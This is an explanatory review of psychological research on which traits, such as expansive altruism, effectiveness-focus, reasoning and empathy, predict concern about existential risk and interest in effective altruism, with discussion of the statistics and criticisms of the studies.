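# Psychological traits that predict concern about existential risk and commitment to effective altruism

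## What exactly do these studies measure?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and a set of ideas about using evidence and reason to do as much good as possible with given resources. It emerged around 2010. Its adherents (EAs) tend to work on global poverty and health, animal welfare, and risks that could wipe out humanity, as Schubert and Caviola (2024) describe in *Effective Altruism and the Human Mind*. Much of the case for EA rests on how much charities differ in effectiveness. Caviola, Schubert and Greene point out in *The Psychology of (In)Effective Altruism* that a $100 donation can save one person in a poor country from going blind from trachoma, while training a guide dog for one blind person in a rich country costs $50,000. Some EAs respond by giving money, such as the members of Giving What We Can, one of the movement's first organisations, who pledge at least 10% of their income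 to effective charities. Other EAs choose their careers by the same reasoning.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. Common examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, runaway climate change and artificial intelligence that escapes human control. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola et al., 2026) cites a survey of 80 specialists whose median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 6%. Many EAs care about these risks because of the future lives that extinction would prevent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives 10<sup>16</sup> as a conservative estimate of the number of possible future human lives. If that is right, and if future lives count as much as present ones, then lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million has an expected value of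 ten billion lives.

The argument for prioritizing existential risk multiplies a moral quantity (how much extinction would destroy) by a factual one (how likely it is). People can accept either estimate without the other, and a questionnaire about "concern" may measure one, both, or something else.

### Four outcomes

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) measures how bad people judge human extinction to be. In a sample of 183 Americans, 78% called it bad. Because most people answer that question the same way, it does little to distinguish between them, so the study also used a harder one, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants compared no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everybody. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference in badness was greater between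 the first two or the last two. Choosing the last two counts as finding extinction "uniquely bad", because only that difference includes the loss of the whole future. In a British sample, 50 of 213 people made that choice. Someone who finds extinction appalling because billions would die may not choose the last two, so the question measures a particular reason for finding extinction bad.

Priority is a separate measure, and the results depend a lot on how the question is worded. Coleman and colleagues found that 63% of a US sample agreed that reducing extinction risk should be society's very highest priority. When a different US sample ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Worry is related to priority, but it is a feeling, and a person can worry a lot about a risk without wanting to move health funding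 towards it.

The same research also measured how likely people think extinction is. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%. (The narrower estimate of how likely AI is to cause extinction or a comparable disaster is often called P(doom).) Asked how high the chance would have to be for extinction to deserve top priority, the median American answered 30%. Coleman and colleagues then tried to lower that threshold in an experiment with 1,000 people. Half first considered a risk to a city of one million, which made the larger stakes of extinction easier to see. Their median threshold was 9.5%, against 20% for the other half. Yet when both halves chose between extinction and everyday issues on a scale from −3 to +3, their average answers were 0.64 and 0.54, a difference that chance could easily produce. People do not seem to set priorities by checking a probability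 against a threshold.

The last thing these studies measure is commitment, such as donating money, volunteering or changing careers. Researchers mostly rely on self-reports, and often only on what people say they would consider doing. Schubert and Caviola warn of an "intention–behavior gap" between what people intend to do and what they do.

Suppose a nurse, Ruth, thinks extinction would be the worst thing that could happen. She scores 7 out of 7 on badness and picks the gap between 80% and 100%, because she cares about all the people who would never live. She also thinks some people would survive any war or plague, and puts the chance of extinction this century at one in 100,000. A trait such as willingness to help distant strangers could well predict Ruth's badness score, since caring about far-off people is part of why the loss looks so large to her. But it has no direct bearing on whether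 a virus could reach every island. Such a trait could raise her probability only indirectly, perhaps because she reads more about the subject, mixes with people whose estimates are high, or lets dread affect her judgment. Schubert (2019), in a post also titled *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, likewise lists people's estimates of whether humanity will survive separately from their moral judgments about possible futures.

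### The traits

Psychologists have tried a fairly small set of traits as predictors of these outcomes. The sample items below are mostly paraphrases.

| Trait | What a high scorer does | Sample item |
|---|---|---|
| Expansive altruism | Spends time or money on others, including distant people who stir little emotion | I would change career if that improved the lives of people in need |
| Effectiveness-focus | Chooses what does the most good, even when the trade-off is uncomfortable | "helping one person is less valuable than helping two people to the same extent" |
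| Need for cognition | Enjoys effortful thinking | I prefer complex problems to simple ones |
| Cognitive reflection | Checks and overrides a wrong first answer | A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. What does the ball cost? |
| Actively open-minded thinking | Looks for and weighs evidence against their own view | "People should search actively for reasons why they might be wrong" |
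| Impartial beneficence | Gives everyone's welfare equal weight and accepts sacrifice | A person must give up a leg if nothing else will save someone's life in an emergency |
| Instrumental harm | Accepts harming some people to help more | It is right to harm an innocent person when several others cannot get help any other way |
| Longtermism | Holds that the welfare of far-future people matters greatly and should guide action now | We should care a lot about how people fare thousands of years from now |

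Only cognitive reflection is measured by a test with right answers. In one question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people think of 10 cents for the ball, but then the pair would cost $1.20; the answer is 5 cents. Everything else in the table is self-reported. Actively open-minded thinking is a step further removed from behaviour because its items concern how people believe one *ought* to think, as Schubert and Caviola point out.

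The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a questionnaire from the philosopher Guy Kahane and colleagues, has two parts, impartial beneficence and instrumental harm. These seem closely related to expansive altruism and effectiveness-focus, but the EA versions are milder. An expansive altruist can still put family first, and an effectiveness-focused donor only declines to fund the weaker charity, which is quite different from hurting someone.

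Some of these measures also overlap. One of the six items on the expansive altruism scale is the longtermism item in the table, so a correlation between expansive altruism and concern for the far future is partly a correlation between a question and itself. Another item is about changing career, so the same problem affects the correlation of 0.49 that Schubert and Caviola report between expansive altruism and openness to a career change for greater impact.

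### Reading the numbers

A correlation, written *r*, runs from −1 to 1 and describes how closely two scores move together. Its square is the share of the variation in one score that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for. So *r* = 0.3 "explains" 9% of the variance, which doesn't imply causation, and leaves 91% to other influences and measurement error. Standard deviations, the usual unit of spread, are often a more useful way to think about a correlation. In a bell-shaped distribution, about two thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of the mean. With *r* = 0.3, people one standard deviation above average on the trait are, on average, 0.3 standard deviations above average on the outcome.

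Expansive altruism correlated at 0.42 with whether Americans said they would consider giving away 10% of their income, explaining 18% of the variance. Among 938 New York University students, it correlated at only 0.11 with donating the $20 they had earned by taking the survey, explaining about 1% of the variance. The samples differ in other ways, and a single $20 choice is a crude measure, so the difference between saying they would consider giving and donating may not explain the whole drop.

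Researchers often compare groups using Cohen's *d*, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism*, report that the EAs in their sample gave 15.6% of their income on average and members of the public 3.7%. The gap is 11.9 percentage points and the pooled standard deviation is about 12, so *d* is close to 1. The donations don't follow bell curves, so this doesn't mean, as it otherwise would, that about 84% of EAs gave more than the average member of the public. The EAs' standard deviation (18 points) is larger than their mean, which suggests that a few people who gave very large shares of their income raise the average. The gap is 2.2 standard deviations when divided by the public's standard deviation alone, which is only 5.4 points.

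Studies use odds ratios when the outcome is a yes or a no. The odds are the number of people who say yes divided by the number who say no, and an odds ratio is the factor by which the odds change when a trait goes up one step. In their US sample, Schubert, Caviola and Faber reported an odds ratio of 1.2 for cognitive reflection as a predictor of finding extinction uniquely bad. Without any prompting, 27 of 144 Americans found it uniquely bad, so the odds were 27 to 117, or 0.23. Multiplying by 1.2 gives 0.28, which raises the share from 19% to about 22%. The paper gives a larger ratio, 1.6, for the British sample, but this looks like a mistake. The coefficient there is 0.15, which corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.16 (*e* to the power 0.15). The US coefficient of 0.21 is consistent with the reported ratio of 1.2.

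Scale reliability is how consistently a set of items measures one thing. The common statistic is Cronbach's alpha, which rises when people's answers to the items correlate more strongly and when there are more items. For example, six items with an average correlation of 0.4 give an alpha of 0.8. When Law and colleagues combined all their measures of empathy, alpha was 0.20, so they dropped the measures that did not fit and reached 0.79. Their reasoning composite had an alpha of 0.69.

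Low reliability pulls correlations towards zero. The expected observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If a trait measured with a reliability of 0.69 and an outcome measured with a reliability of 0.8 truly correlate at 0.4, researchers can expect to observe a correlation of about 0.3. This matters most for probability estimates, which often rest on a single question. Coleman and colleagues caution that such estimates could depend heavily on the question's exact wording and that many people struggle with probabilities. A weak correlation between a trait and people's estimates of extinction risk may therefore be partly due to noise in the estimates.

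### Members against the public, and newcomers

Most of the evidence comes from two designs. In one, researchers compare people who already belong to the movement with people who do not. Law and colleagues recruited EAs through the Giving What We Can Slack channel, the Effective Altruism Forum and the X account of the philosopher Peter Singer, and paid them $15 each. Of the 206 who finished the survey, they excluded 87 for failing attention checks or sharing an internet address, leaving 119. They compared these with 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger and 176 members of the public from Prolific, a paid survey site, who were matched to the altruists on nationality, gender and age but not education.

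Comparing EAs with the public cannot by itself show why the two groups differ on a trait. The trait may have drawn people to the movement, or membership may have changed them. For example, spending a few years on a forum where people value careful argument might lead anyone to describe themselves as open-minded. The EAs who notice a survey link and complete a long questionnaire may also not be typical EAs. Law and colleagues measured empathy and reasoning only as standing differences between people, and they call for experiments to determine the direction of causation. They had planned to recruit 319 people per group but had only 119 EAs. That gave them an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.25 among EAs, so they could easily have missed weaker correlations.

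The other design uses people who are new to effective altruism. Schubert and Caviola, with David Althaus and Joshua Lewis, wrote more than 100 statements about helping others and asked 534 Americans how far they agreed. They used the responses to identify two traits, expansive altruism and effectiveness-focus. Some of these participants also read a short introduction to effective altruism and rated their agreement and their interest in learning more. Newcomers cannot have picked up the traits from being in the movement, so this design removes the largest ambiguity in studies that compare members with other people.

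The correlation between expansive altruism and interest in effective altruism could have other explanations. Left-wing Americans scored higher on expansive altruism (*r* = 0.33), and if they also like effective altruism for political reasons, the trait will look more influential than it is. People who tend to agree with any statement will score high on both the trait and interest, since they answer both sets of questions in one sitting. Random assignment would deal with such problems, but psychologists can't randomly assign personality traits. They can do it with what people read, as when Schubert, Caviola and Faber reminded a random group of British participants about the long-term consequences of each catastrophe and compared their answers with those of people who got no reminder.

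Interest is also only an early step toward commitment. In the New York University survey, 25% of students agreed with effective altruism's key ideas after a brief introduction, while 7.4% showed that they clearly understood what effective altruism was. A trait that predicts a favorable reaction to a brief introduction may not predict who still gives away a tenth of their income five years later.

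## Which moral attitudes predict interest in effective altruism?

In the research so far, expansive altruism and effectiveness-focus best predict interest in effective altruism. Most of the evidence comes from the project that identified the two traits. Lucius Caviola, David Althaus, Stefan Schubert and Joshua Lewis posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum on 25 February 2022. Schubert and Caviola later based a chapter of their book on the project and added a larger survey of students.

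The team wanted to find "proto-EAs", their term for people who like effective altruism when they first hear about it. They doubted that brief, cheap interventions could change what people care about morally, so they thought outreach might achieve more by looking for people already inclined towards effective altruism. They thought the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale was too extreme to use for finding such people.

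### Building the scales

The team started with more than 100 statements and dropped those that did not predict the study's outcomes, which were agreement with effective altruism's key principles, interest in learning more, and willingness to change career to have more impact. This step later drew the sharpest criticism of the study. The team then collected more answers from Americans on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks, and ran a factor analysis without predicting which factors would appear.

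Factor analysis starts from a table of the correlations between every pair of statements. It treats each answer as a hidden trait multiplied by a number called a loading, plus a part specific to that statement. If two statements load 0.7 and 0.6 on the same trait, their answers should correlate at 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. If they load on two different traits that correlate at 0.23, their answers should correlate at about 0.10. Software looks for the loadings that best reproduce the actual table, and researchers judge how many traits they need. The team first used exploratory factor analysis, in which any statement may load on any trait. They then used confirmatory factor analysis, fixing in advance which statements belong together and checking how well that arrangement fit.

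Two factors gave the most robust solution. Some of the statements behind expansive altruism are about giving up money or time, and others are about caring for distant people. These are different ideas, since a generous person could spend everything on the neighbors. But people who agreed with one kind tended to agree with the other, closely enough to form one trait. Besides the statements about changing career and about people thousands of years from now, the scale covers:

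- wanting to use a lot of one's money or time to improve the world once one's family has the basics
- being willing to make big sacrifices for strangers one will never meet
- thinking that people in rich countries should donate a substantial share of their income
- thinking that suffering matters about equally whatever the species

The last of these could mean either that a mouse's worst day matters as much as a person's, or only that equal amounts of suffering matter equally. The team proposed a clearer wording but did not test it.

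Before rating the effectiveness-focus statements, participants imagine that they want to do good with limited time or money, that the stakes are high, and that every option does some good. They then rate, for example, whether they should follow the evidence to the most effective option even if they feel drawn to another one, whether it is right to pass over one person in order to help more people, and whether it is wrong to do a little good when they could do much more. The team made these statements uncomfortable on purpose, because nearly everyone endorses effectiveness in the abstract. They did not mean to define effective altruism as an obligation, but they kept some statements about what would be "wrong" because these distinguished well between people and predicted the outcomes particularly well.

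Both scales run from 1 to 7. Americans averaged 4.4 on each, slightly above the midpoint, with a standard deviation of 1.1. Cronbach's alpha was 0.80 for expansive altruism and 0.83 for effectiveness-focus, which is good for six-item scales.

### How separate are the two traits?

Among the 534 Americans, expansive altruism and effectiveness-focus correlated at only 0.23, so each accounts for about 5% of the variance in the other. Measurement noise explains little of this weakness, since correcting for the reliabilities of the two scales raises the correlation only to about 0.28. Every statement on both scales is also positively worded, so some people's tendency to agree with any statement inflates the correlation.

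Because the correlation is weak, fewer people score high on both scales. If scores follow a bell curve, about 29% of Americans should score 5 or higher on each scale. The share scoring 5 or higher on both would be 29% if the traits were perfectly correlated and about 9% if they were unrelated. The actual figure was 14%.

The study found two factors, but the data could have shown one, three or four. The two traits also predict quite different things, which isn't obvious from their names. One forum commenter called the whole study close to a non-result because it found that effective altruists like being altruistic and like being effective, which seems too harsh to me.

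### What each trait predicts

After reading a short text on effective altruism's key ideas, 259 of the Americans answered questions about their interest in it. The last two columns show each trait's correlation with their answers.

| Outcome | Average answer | Expansive altruism | Effectiveness-focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the ideas (1–7) | 4.8 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Interest in learning more (1–7) | 4.1 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
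| Interest in signing up for a newsletter | 24% yes | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Interest in reading a book about it | 56% yes | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Would consider donating 10% of income | 45% yes | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Open to changing career | 48% yes | 0.49 | 0.19 |

Effectiveness-focus mostly predicts whether people agree with effective altruism, while expansive altruism mostly predicts whether they say they would act on it. Effectiveness-focus alone explains 24% of the variance in agreement, and adding expansive altruism raises this to about 29%. Expansive altruism alone explains 22% of the variance in interest in learning more, and adding effectiveness-focus raises this only to 23%.

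Some of the larger numbers are partly circular. The career question resembles a statement on the expansive altruism scale, and the question about donating 10% resembles the scale's statement about how much people in rich countries should give. The link between effectiveness-focus and agreement has the same problem, because someone who has just endorsed choosing "the option that does the most good per resource invested" will probably also like a text that recommends it.

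The charitable giving tasks are less vulnerable to this, since participants had to make choices rather than agree with statements. In one task, they could keep a sum of money, give it to their favorite charity, or give it to a highly effective charity for the world's poorest people. Expansive altruism correlated at 0.34 with the total they gave, while effectiveness-focus correlated at only 0.09. Both traits predicted the share of their donations that went to the effective charity (0.29 and 0.26).

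In the tasks that were only about how to help, expansive altruism predicted almost nothing (correlations from −0.08 to 0.08). People high in effectiveness-focus were more likely to help many statistical victims over one identifiable victim (0.29), to put all their money into the better charity instead of splitting it (0.25), to choose effectiveness over an equal distribution (0.21), and to take a risky option with a higher expected value (0.16). They were also more likely to think it wrong to donate ineffectively (0.40), although that question closely resembles one of the scale's own statements.

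The data fit a model in which each of the two traits adds to agreement with effective altruism, whatever the person's score on the other. Under that model, the correlations in the table imply that people who score 5 or higher on both scales should rate their agreement at about 5.9, and the 32 people in that group averaged 5.8. Schubert and Caviola make a stronger suggestion, that people may need high scores on both scales to find effective altruism immediately appealing. If so, having both traits should raise agreement beyond the sum of their separate effects, and there is no sign that it does.

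### Who scores high?

Politics was the strongest demographic predictor. Left-wing Americans scored higher on both expansive altruism and effectiveness-focus, but the correlation with effectiveness-focus was only 0.16, half that with expansive altruism. Older people scored slightly lower on both. Religious people scored a little lower on effectiveness-focus (−0.16) and about the same as others on expansive altruism.

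Women scored higher on expansive altruism (0.12) and men scored higher on effectiveness-focus (0.21). Among the 75 people who scored 5 or higher on both scales, 73% were men, so about 19% of the men in the sample and 8% of the women reached that level. This is a large gap, but it is based on only about 20 women. Among the 15 people who scored 6 or higher on both scales, 60% were men.

People with more education scored lower on expansive altruism (−0.18), even after the team controlled for age, and this finding surprised readers most. The team traced it mainly to two statements, one about changing career and one about the suffering of other species. People who have spent years earning a degree may not want to leave the field they trained for, but that would not explain the answers about other species. The pattern may also be specific to people who take surveys on Mechanical Turk. Field of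 study made no difference to either trait, although people with science and engineering degrees were more likely to consider donating 10% (0.22).

### Students, applicants and members

The researchers also gave the scales to 96 students recruited through New York University's business school and 226 effective altruists recruited through social media. Others have since used the scales with other groups. The last two columns show how many people reached each level on both scales.

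| Group | People | Expansive altruism (average) | Effectiveness-focus (average) | 5 or higher on both | 6 or higher on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US public | 534 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 14% | 3% |
| NYU, through the business school | 96 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 6% | 2% |
| NYU, all subjects | 938 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 11.8% | 1.7% |
| Stanford class on human extinction | 27 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 4% | 0% |
| Applicants to a Dutch introductory course | 110 | 5.6 | 5.2 | 51% | 15% |
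| Self-described effective altruists | 226 | 5.6 | 6.0 | 81% | 33% |

The 96 students are a useful check because almost none of them could say what effective altruism was. Expansive altruism predicted both their agreement with the ideas (0.46) and their willingness to consider donating 10% (0.47). Effectiveness-focus again predicted agreement (0.35) much better than willingness to donate (0.06). The two traits correlated at 0.11, which is indistinguishable from zero in a sample this small.

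Vael Gates ran a quick version with first-year students in a Stanford class called "Preventing Human Extinction", where Gates was a teaching assistant. Although these students had chosen a course on extinction, their averages were close to those of the NYU students. Only one of the 27 scored above 5 on both scales. The sample is too small to show whether the true share differs from the 14% among the US public. The two shares also aren't directly comparable, because Gates counted only scores above 5, while the original team also counted scores of exactly 5. Still, the results suggest that people can be curious about extinction without scoring unusually high on these traits.

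Effective altruists scored higher than the public on both traits, by about 1.6 standard deviations on effectiveness-focus and 1.2 on expansive altruism. Among effective altruists, how strongly people identified with the movement correlated about equally with expansive altruism (0.37) and effectiveness-focus (0.35). Not all members had high levels of both traits, and about a fifth scored below 5 on at least one scale.

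The Dutch applicants scored similarly to members on expansive altruism and between members and the public on effectiveness-focus. However, they answered the questions on an application form for an effective altruism course, where the preferred answers are easy to guess, and the scales' creators had warned against using the scales for selection. The creators added that the expansive altruism scale probably favors people who deceive themselves and penalizes scrupulous people, who may hesitate to claim that they would make great sacrifices.

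High scores are far more common than effective altruists. Because 81% of EAs and 14% of the public score at least 5 on both scales, high scorers are about six times as likely as the average person to be EAs. But if one American in 10,000 is an EA, that is still only about six in every 10,000 high scorers. Some of the rest may not have heard of the movement. In the survey of 938 NYU students, 8.8% agreed with the ideas, wanted to learn more and scored high on both scales, but only about one in seven of those students already knew what effective altruism was. Others may agree without much wanting to act. Nearly a quarter of the American sample said they would be interested in a newsletter, but only 22 of the 938 students clicked on a link to sign up for one.

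### Did the researchers build in the result?

The strongest criticism came from an anonymous forum commenter, who objected to dropping statements because they failed to predict the outcomes. The commenter argued that a statement belongs on a scale if it measures the trait, even if it predicts little, and that a statement that predicts well may measure something else. Choosing statements because they predict the outcomes can therefore make the traits look like stronger predictors than they are.

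This can happen through luck or contamination. Out of more than 100 statements, some will predict the outcomes in a particular sample by chance, and they will predict them less well when other people answer. Contamination occurs when a statement is kept because it resembles the outcome, as the one about changing career does. Such a statement will go on predicting the outcome in every new sample, but it won't help much to explain why people are interested in effective altruism.

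The two traits' correlations with interest in effective altruism were on average about a quarter smaller in the larger NYU survey than in the American sample. Schubert and Caviola report that expansive altruism correlated at 0.29 with liking the introductory text and 0.30 with interest in learning more, compared with 0.32 and 0.47 in the American sample. For effectiveness-focus, the correlations were 0.34 and 0.17, compared with 0.49 and 0.21. Students may differ from Mechanical Turk workers in ways that weaken the correlations, so luck in choosing the statements may not explain the whole drop. The correlation between the two traits hardly changed (0.24), so the best replicated finding of the project is that they are separate.

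To check for contamination, the commenter reanalyzed the team's data with the traits and the outcomes in a single statistical model. The results were consistent with contamination, and the model fitted worse than the team's separate analyses of each scale. The commenter suggested that a better test would be to substitute a similar questionnaire from elsewhere, such as a scale that measures belief in a general duty to care for others, and see whether it also predicts interest.

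The team listed several weaknesses. People may exaggerate their altruism to look good, and the positively worded statements may have raised the averages. The team also did not correct their p-values for the number of tests. A p-value is the probability of getting a correlation at least as large as the observed one if the true correlation is zero, so anyone who runs enough tests will get some small p-values by chance. The American results include about fifty correlations. After correcting for that many tests, correlations above roughly 0.2 would still be statistically significant in the sample of 259, but smaller ones, such as the preference for higher expected value (0.16), would be in doubt. The correlation of 0.49 between effectiveness-focus and agreement would remain significant, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.39 to 0.58.

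### Do other moral measures agree?

The separate *Kagan and Fitz survey* comes close to the test the commenter wanted, because it used existing questionnaires whose items had not been chosen to predict interest in effective altruism. In it, 530 Americans read an introduction to evidence-based giving and rated seven statements about their support for effective altruism. They also divided $100 among a deworming charity, a charity that grants wishes to sick children, a school choir and themselves. Then they completed a range of measures, including personality, empathy, moral values and reasoning.

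Two of the best predictors of support, empathy and a tendency to "maximize", resemble the two traits. Maximizing means looking for the best option instead of settling for one that is good enough. It applies to buying a phone as much as to giving to charity, so its link with support is less circular than the link between effectiveness-focus and agreement. The best model in the survey accounted for 41% of the variance in support, but Kagan and Fitz had many measures to choose from, and a model picked that way usually does worse on new people. Participants also read the introduction before answering any questions, so some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to hear.

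In the sample of 259 Americans, people who said they felt more concern for others in distress scored much higher on expansive altruism (a correlation of 0.48), but neither higher nor lower on effectiveness-focus (0.00). This is perhaps the most useful addition, since effective altruists are often stereotyped as cold calculators. Among utilitarian attitudes, impartial beneficence correlated at 0.62 with expansive altruism and 0.34 with effectiveness-focus. Acceptance of instrumental harm was almost uncorrelated with expansive altruism (0.02) but correlated at 0.34 with effectiveness-focus. The team called that last link weak. The anonymous commenter disagreed, because 0.34 is large by the standards of research on differences between people, and the commenter seems right. People who are comfortable passing over one person to help many are also somewhat more comfortable with harming one to help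 many.

Survey findings on gender are mixed. Kagan and Fitz found women more supportive of effective altruism, even after controlling for their greater generosity. Women in the sample of 259 agreed with it slightly less than men did (−0.18), and gender made no reliable difference in the survey of 938 NYU students. The movement's male majority therefore doesn't seem to come from a consistent difference in how men and women first react to the ideas.

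Researchers outside the original team have since used both scales, under the name Effective Altruism Interest Scale. In *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025) analyzed the same people as in their study of empathy and reasoning. Among the EAs, stronger endorsement of impartial beneficence and greater concern about preventing harm each went with higher scores on both scales. Loyalty to family went with lower scores on both. Loyalty to one's wider group went with higher scores, although Law and colleagues had predicted lower ones. They suggest that loyalty can support helping strangers when people draw the group broadly enough. But their model estimated the effects of seven moral values at once from 119 people, and the two kinds of loyalty probably overlap a lot, so group loyalty may have come out positive largely because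 family loyalty was in the same model.

The same data reproduce the gap between EAs and the public on both scales. Law and colleagues report that the organ donors scored above the public on expansive altruism but below it on effectiveness-focus. Participants also made 16 choices between a more effective and a less effective cause, knowing that one choice, picked at random, would send a real dollar to charity. The donors chose the more effective cause more often than the public did, despite their lower effectiveness-focus scores. People can apparently reject the idea that helping one person is worth less than helping two, and still choose to help two.

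## Are effective altruists more reflective and more utilitarian than other people?

On average, effective altruists (EAs) are more reflective and more utilitarian than the public, but they differ about twice as much in their moral views as in how much they reflect. The best evidence comes from a survey in which Law and colleagues compared EAs, organ donors and the public. Organ donors have made large sacrifices for strangers without committing to any theory of how to help, so comparing them with EAs helps separate traits that may be specific to the movement from traits that may go with altruism of any kind.

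### Reasoning

Participants completed five measures of reasoning, two of which have right answers. The cognitive reflection test has seven problems like the one about the bat and the ball. A second test has five problems about common errors in judgment, such as what to expect from the next toss of a fair coin that has come up heads five times in a row. (Heads and tails are still equally likely.) The other three measures are questionnaires about need for cognition, actively open-minded thinking, and how good people think they are at reasoning.

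The table shows how far the average EA and the average organ donor were above or below the average member of the public, in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). The figures come from Law and colleagues.

| Measure | EAs | Organ donors |
|---|---|---|
| Need for cognition | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| Cognitive reflection | 0.52 | −0.40 |
| Judgment problems | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | 0.10 | 0.31 |
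| Self-rated reasoning | −0.05 | −0.02 |

With samples of this size, chance could easily produce a gap of up to about 0.3 for EAs and 0.35 for organ donors. So the EAs scored reliably higher than the public on the first three measures and did not reliably differ from it on the last two. They did better on the problems but did not describe themselves as more logical than other people did.

A gap of half a standard deviation leaves a lot of overlap between the two groups. If scores follow bell curves, about 30% of EAs score below the average member of the public.

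Education could explain part of the gap. The average EA had a bachelor's degree, while the average member of the public had an associate's degree, which usually takes two years in the US. This difference is also about half a standard deviation. The general pattern held when Law and colleagues repeated their comparisons with a subset of the public that was more similar to the EAs, but they did not match participants on education. The organ donors had as much education as the EAs and still did worse than the public on cognitive reflection, so education does not guarantee a high score. But they were also much older, averaging 53 years old, compared with 32 for EAs and 37 for the public.

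The organ donors did worse than the public on one test of reasoning and better on the other, which is odd. Law and colleagues suggest that the judgment problems depend less on suppressing a tempting first answer than the other test does. Familiarity may also matter, because the bat-and-ball problem is famous, and EAs who read popular books about thinking, or people who take a lot of online surveys, may already know the answer. If so, the test partly measures whether people have seen the problem before.

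The evidence on need for cognition is more consistent. In 2018, the EA Survey, a regular questionnaire for members of the movement, included an optional personality section. About 1,500 people rated four statements about need for cognition, such as "The notion of thinking abstractly is appealing to me." For every statement, the most common answer was the most extreme one, and the overall average was 4.35 out of 5. Samples of the American and British public averaged less on the same statements. Most of the EAs were men, who tend to score higher on this trait, but that probably does not account for the whole difference.

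People who answer optional questions at the end of a long survey probably enjoy mental effort more than those who stop, so the average for all EAs may be somewhat lower. So many respondents also give the top answer that the scale cannot separate people who enjoy mental effort from those who enjoy it far more, which weakens any correlation between need for cognition and other things within the movement.

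The evidence on actively open-minded thinking is mixed. *Who gives?*, by Matti Wilks, Jessica McCurdy and Paul Bloom (summarized by the psychology news site PsyPost), compared people who had taken the Giving What We Can pledge with people from the same countries who had not. According to an abstract in *Other data*, a page of notes from a donor-profiling project, the study surveyed 536 people, and pledgers scored higher on both actively open-minded thinking and need for cognition. Law and colleagues also found a difference in need for cognition, but almost none in actively open-minded thinking. Their estimate for the latter was 0.10, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.14 to 0.33, so their sample may have been too small to detect a modest difference.

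### Empathy

Some supporters of effective altruism argue that empathy misleads donors, because people feel it more easily for one child in a photograph than for ten thousand children in a table of statistics. If effective altruists had accepted this argument, or if the movement attracted people who feel little for others, they should score low on empathy.

Law and colleagues found that the average EA was within 0.2 standard deviations of the public on six of seven measures, including concern for people in distress, awareness of one's own emotions, empathy for people outside one's own group, and two kinds of psychopathic traits (callousness and impulsive hostility). The organ donors, who like EAs give a lot to strangers, differed clearly from the public. They reported more concern for others (by 0.45 standard deviations) and more awareness of their own emotions (0.48), and they scored much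 lower on callousness (0.98) and impulsive hostility (0.73).

The exception is a test of recognizing emotions, on which EAs scored 0.69 standard deviations below the public. Participants read 100 statements, such as "I forgot your birthday," and chose the emotion each would most likely cause in the listener. Language may partly explain the lower score, since about 43% of the EAs lived outside the US, Canada, the UK, Australia and New Zealand, compared with 23% of the public. In the Giving What We Can study, where participants identified emotions from faces, pledgers were better than other people at recognizing fear, according to The NonProfit Times' *Revenue And Characteristics Of Donors With Empathy*. So EAs as a group probably do not have trouble reading emotions.

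Law and colleagues then asked whether reasoning and empathy predict altruism within each group. They combined four measures into a reasoning score and four into an empathy score, and put both scores into the same regression. Each coefficient is the average change in the outcome, in standard deviations, when one score rises by one standard deviation and the other stays the same. Asterisks mark statistically significant coefficients.

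| Outcome | EAs: reasoning | EAs: empathy | Public: reasoning | Public: empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves of helping distant strangers over someone close | 0.42* | 0.29* | 0.28* | −0.05 |
| Gives up money for others in hypothetical choices | −0.16 | 0.38* | −0.01 | 0.28* |
| Expansive altruism | 0.21* | 0.38* | −0.06 | 0.33* |
| Effectiveness-focus | 0.42* | 0.16 | 0.08 | −0.05 |
| Sends real money to the more effective cause | 0.41* | 0.32* | 0.12 | 0.03 |

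Among EAs, reasoning and empathy each predicted approval of impartial helping, expansive altruism and effective donations, independently of the other. Both also predicted effective donations among the organ donors (0.28 for reasoning and 0.33 for empathy). This is good evidence that people don't have to choose between empathy and careful reasoning. The pattern was much weaker in the public, where reasoning predicted approval of helping distant strangers, empathy predicted generosity, and neither predicted who chose the more effective cause.

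Law and colleagues also tested whether reasoning and empathy work better together. They found a handful of significant interactions in 21 tests, when chance alone would produce about one. But empathy mattered more for people with weak reasoning in some of these interactions and for people with strong reasoning in others. They called this part of the analysis exploratory, and it would need replication before anyone relied on it.

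Cognitive reflection correlated too weakly with the other reasoning measures to be included in the combined score. In a further analysis with all twelve measures of reasoning and empathy, it did not predict greater altruism in any group. EAs do better than the public on trick problems, but this skill does not seem to make people more altruistic, at least when the other measures are in the model.

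### A problem with the EA sample

Reasoning and empathy together accounted for 41% of the variance in EAs' real donation choices, but only 2% of the variance in the public's choices on the same task. One possible reason is that reasoning matters more to people who have already decided to do as much good as possible, because it helps them work out how. It is also possible that some participants in the EA sample weren't paying attention or weren't EAs.

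Even after removing responses that looked fraudulent, Law and colleagues had to exclude 42% of the EAs who finished their survey. If some careless respondents remained, they would do badly on the judgment problems and the test of emotions, and choose charities almost at random, while attentive EAs would do well on all of these. Mixing the two groups would produce strong correlations between reasoning, recognizing emotions and donating effectively, even if the three were only weakly related among attentive people. Recognizing emotions was in fact the strongest predictor of EAs' donation choices in the analysis with all twelve measures (0.42).

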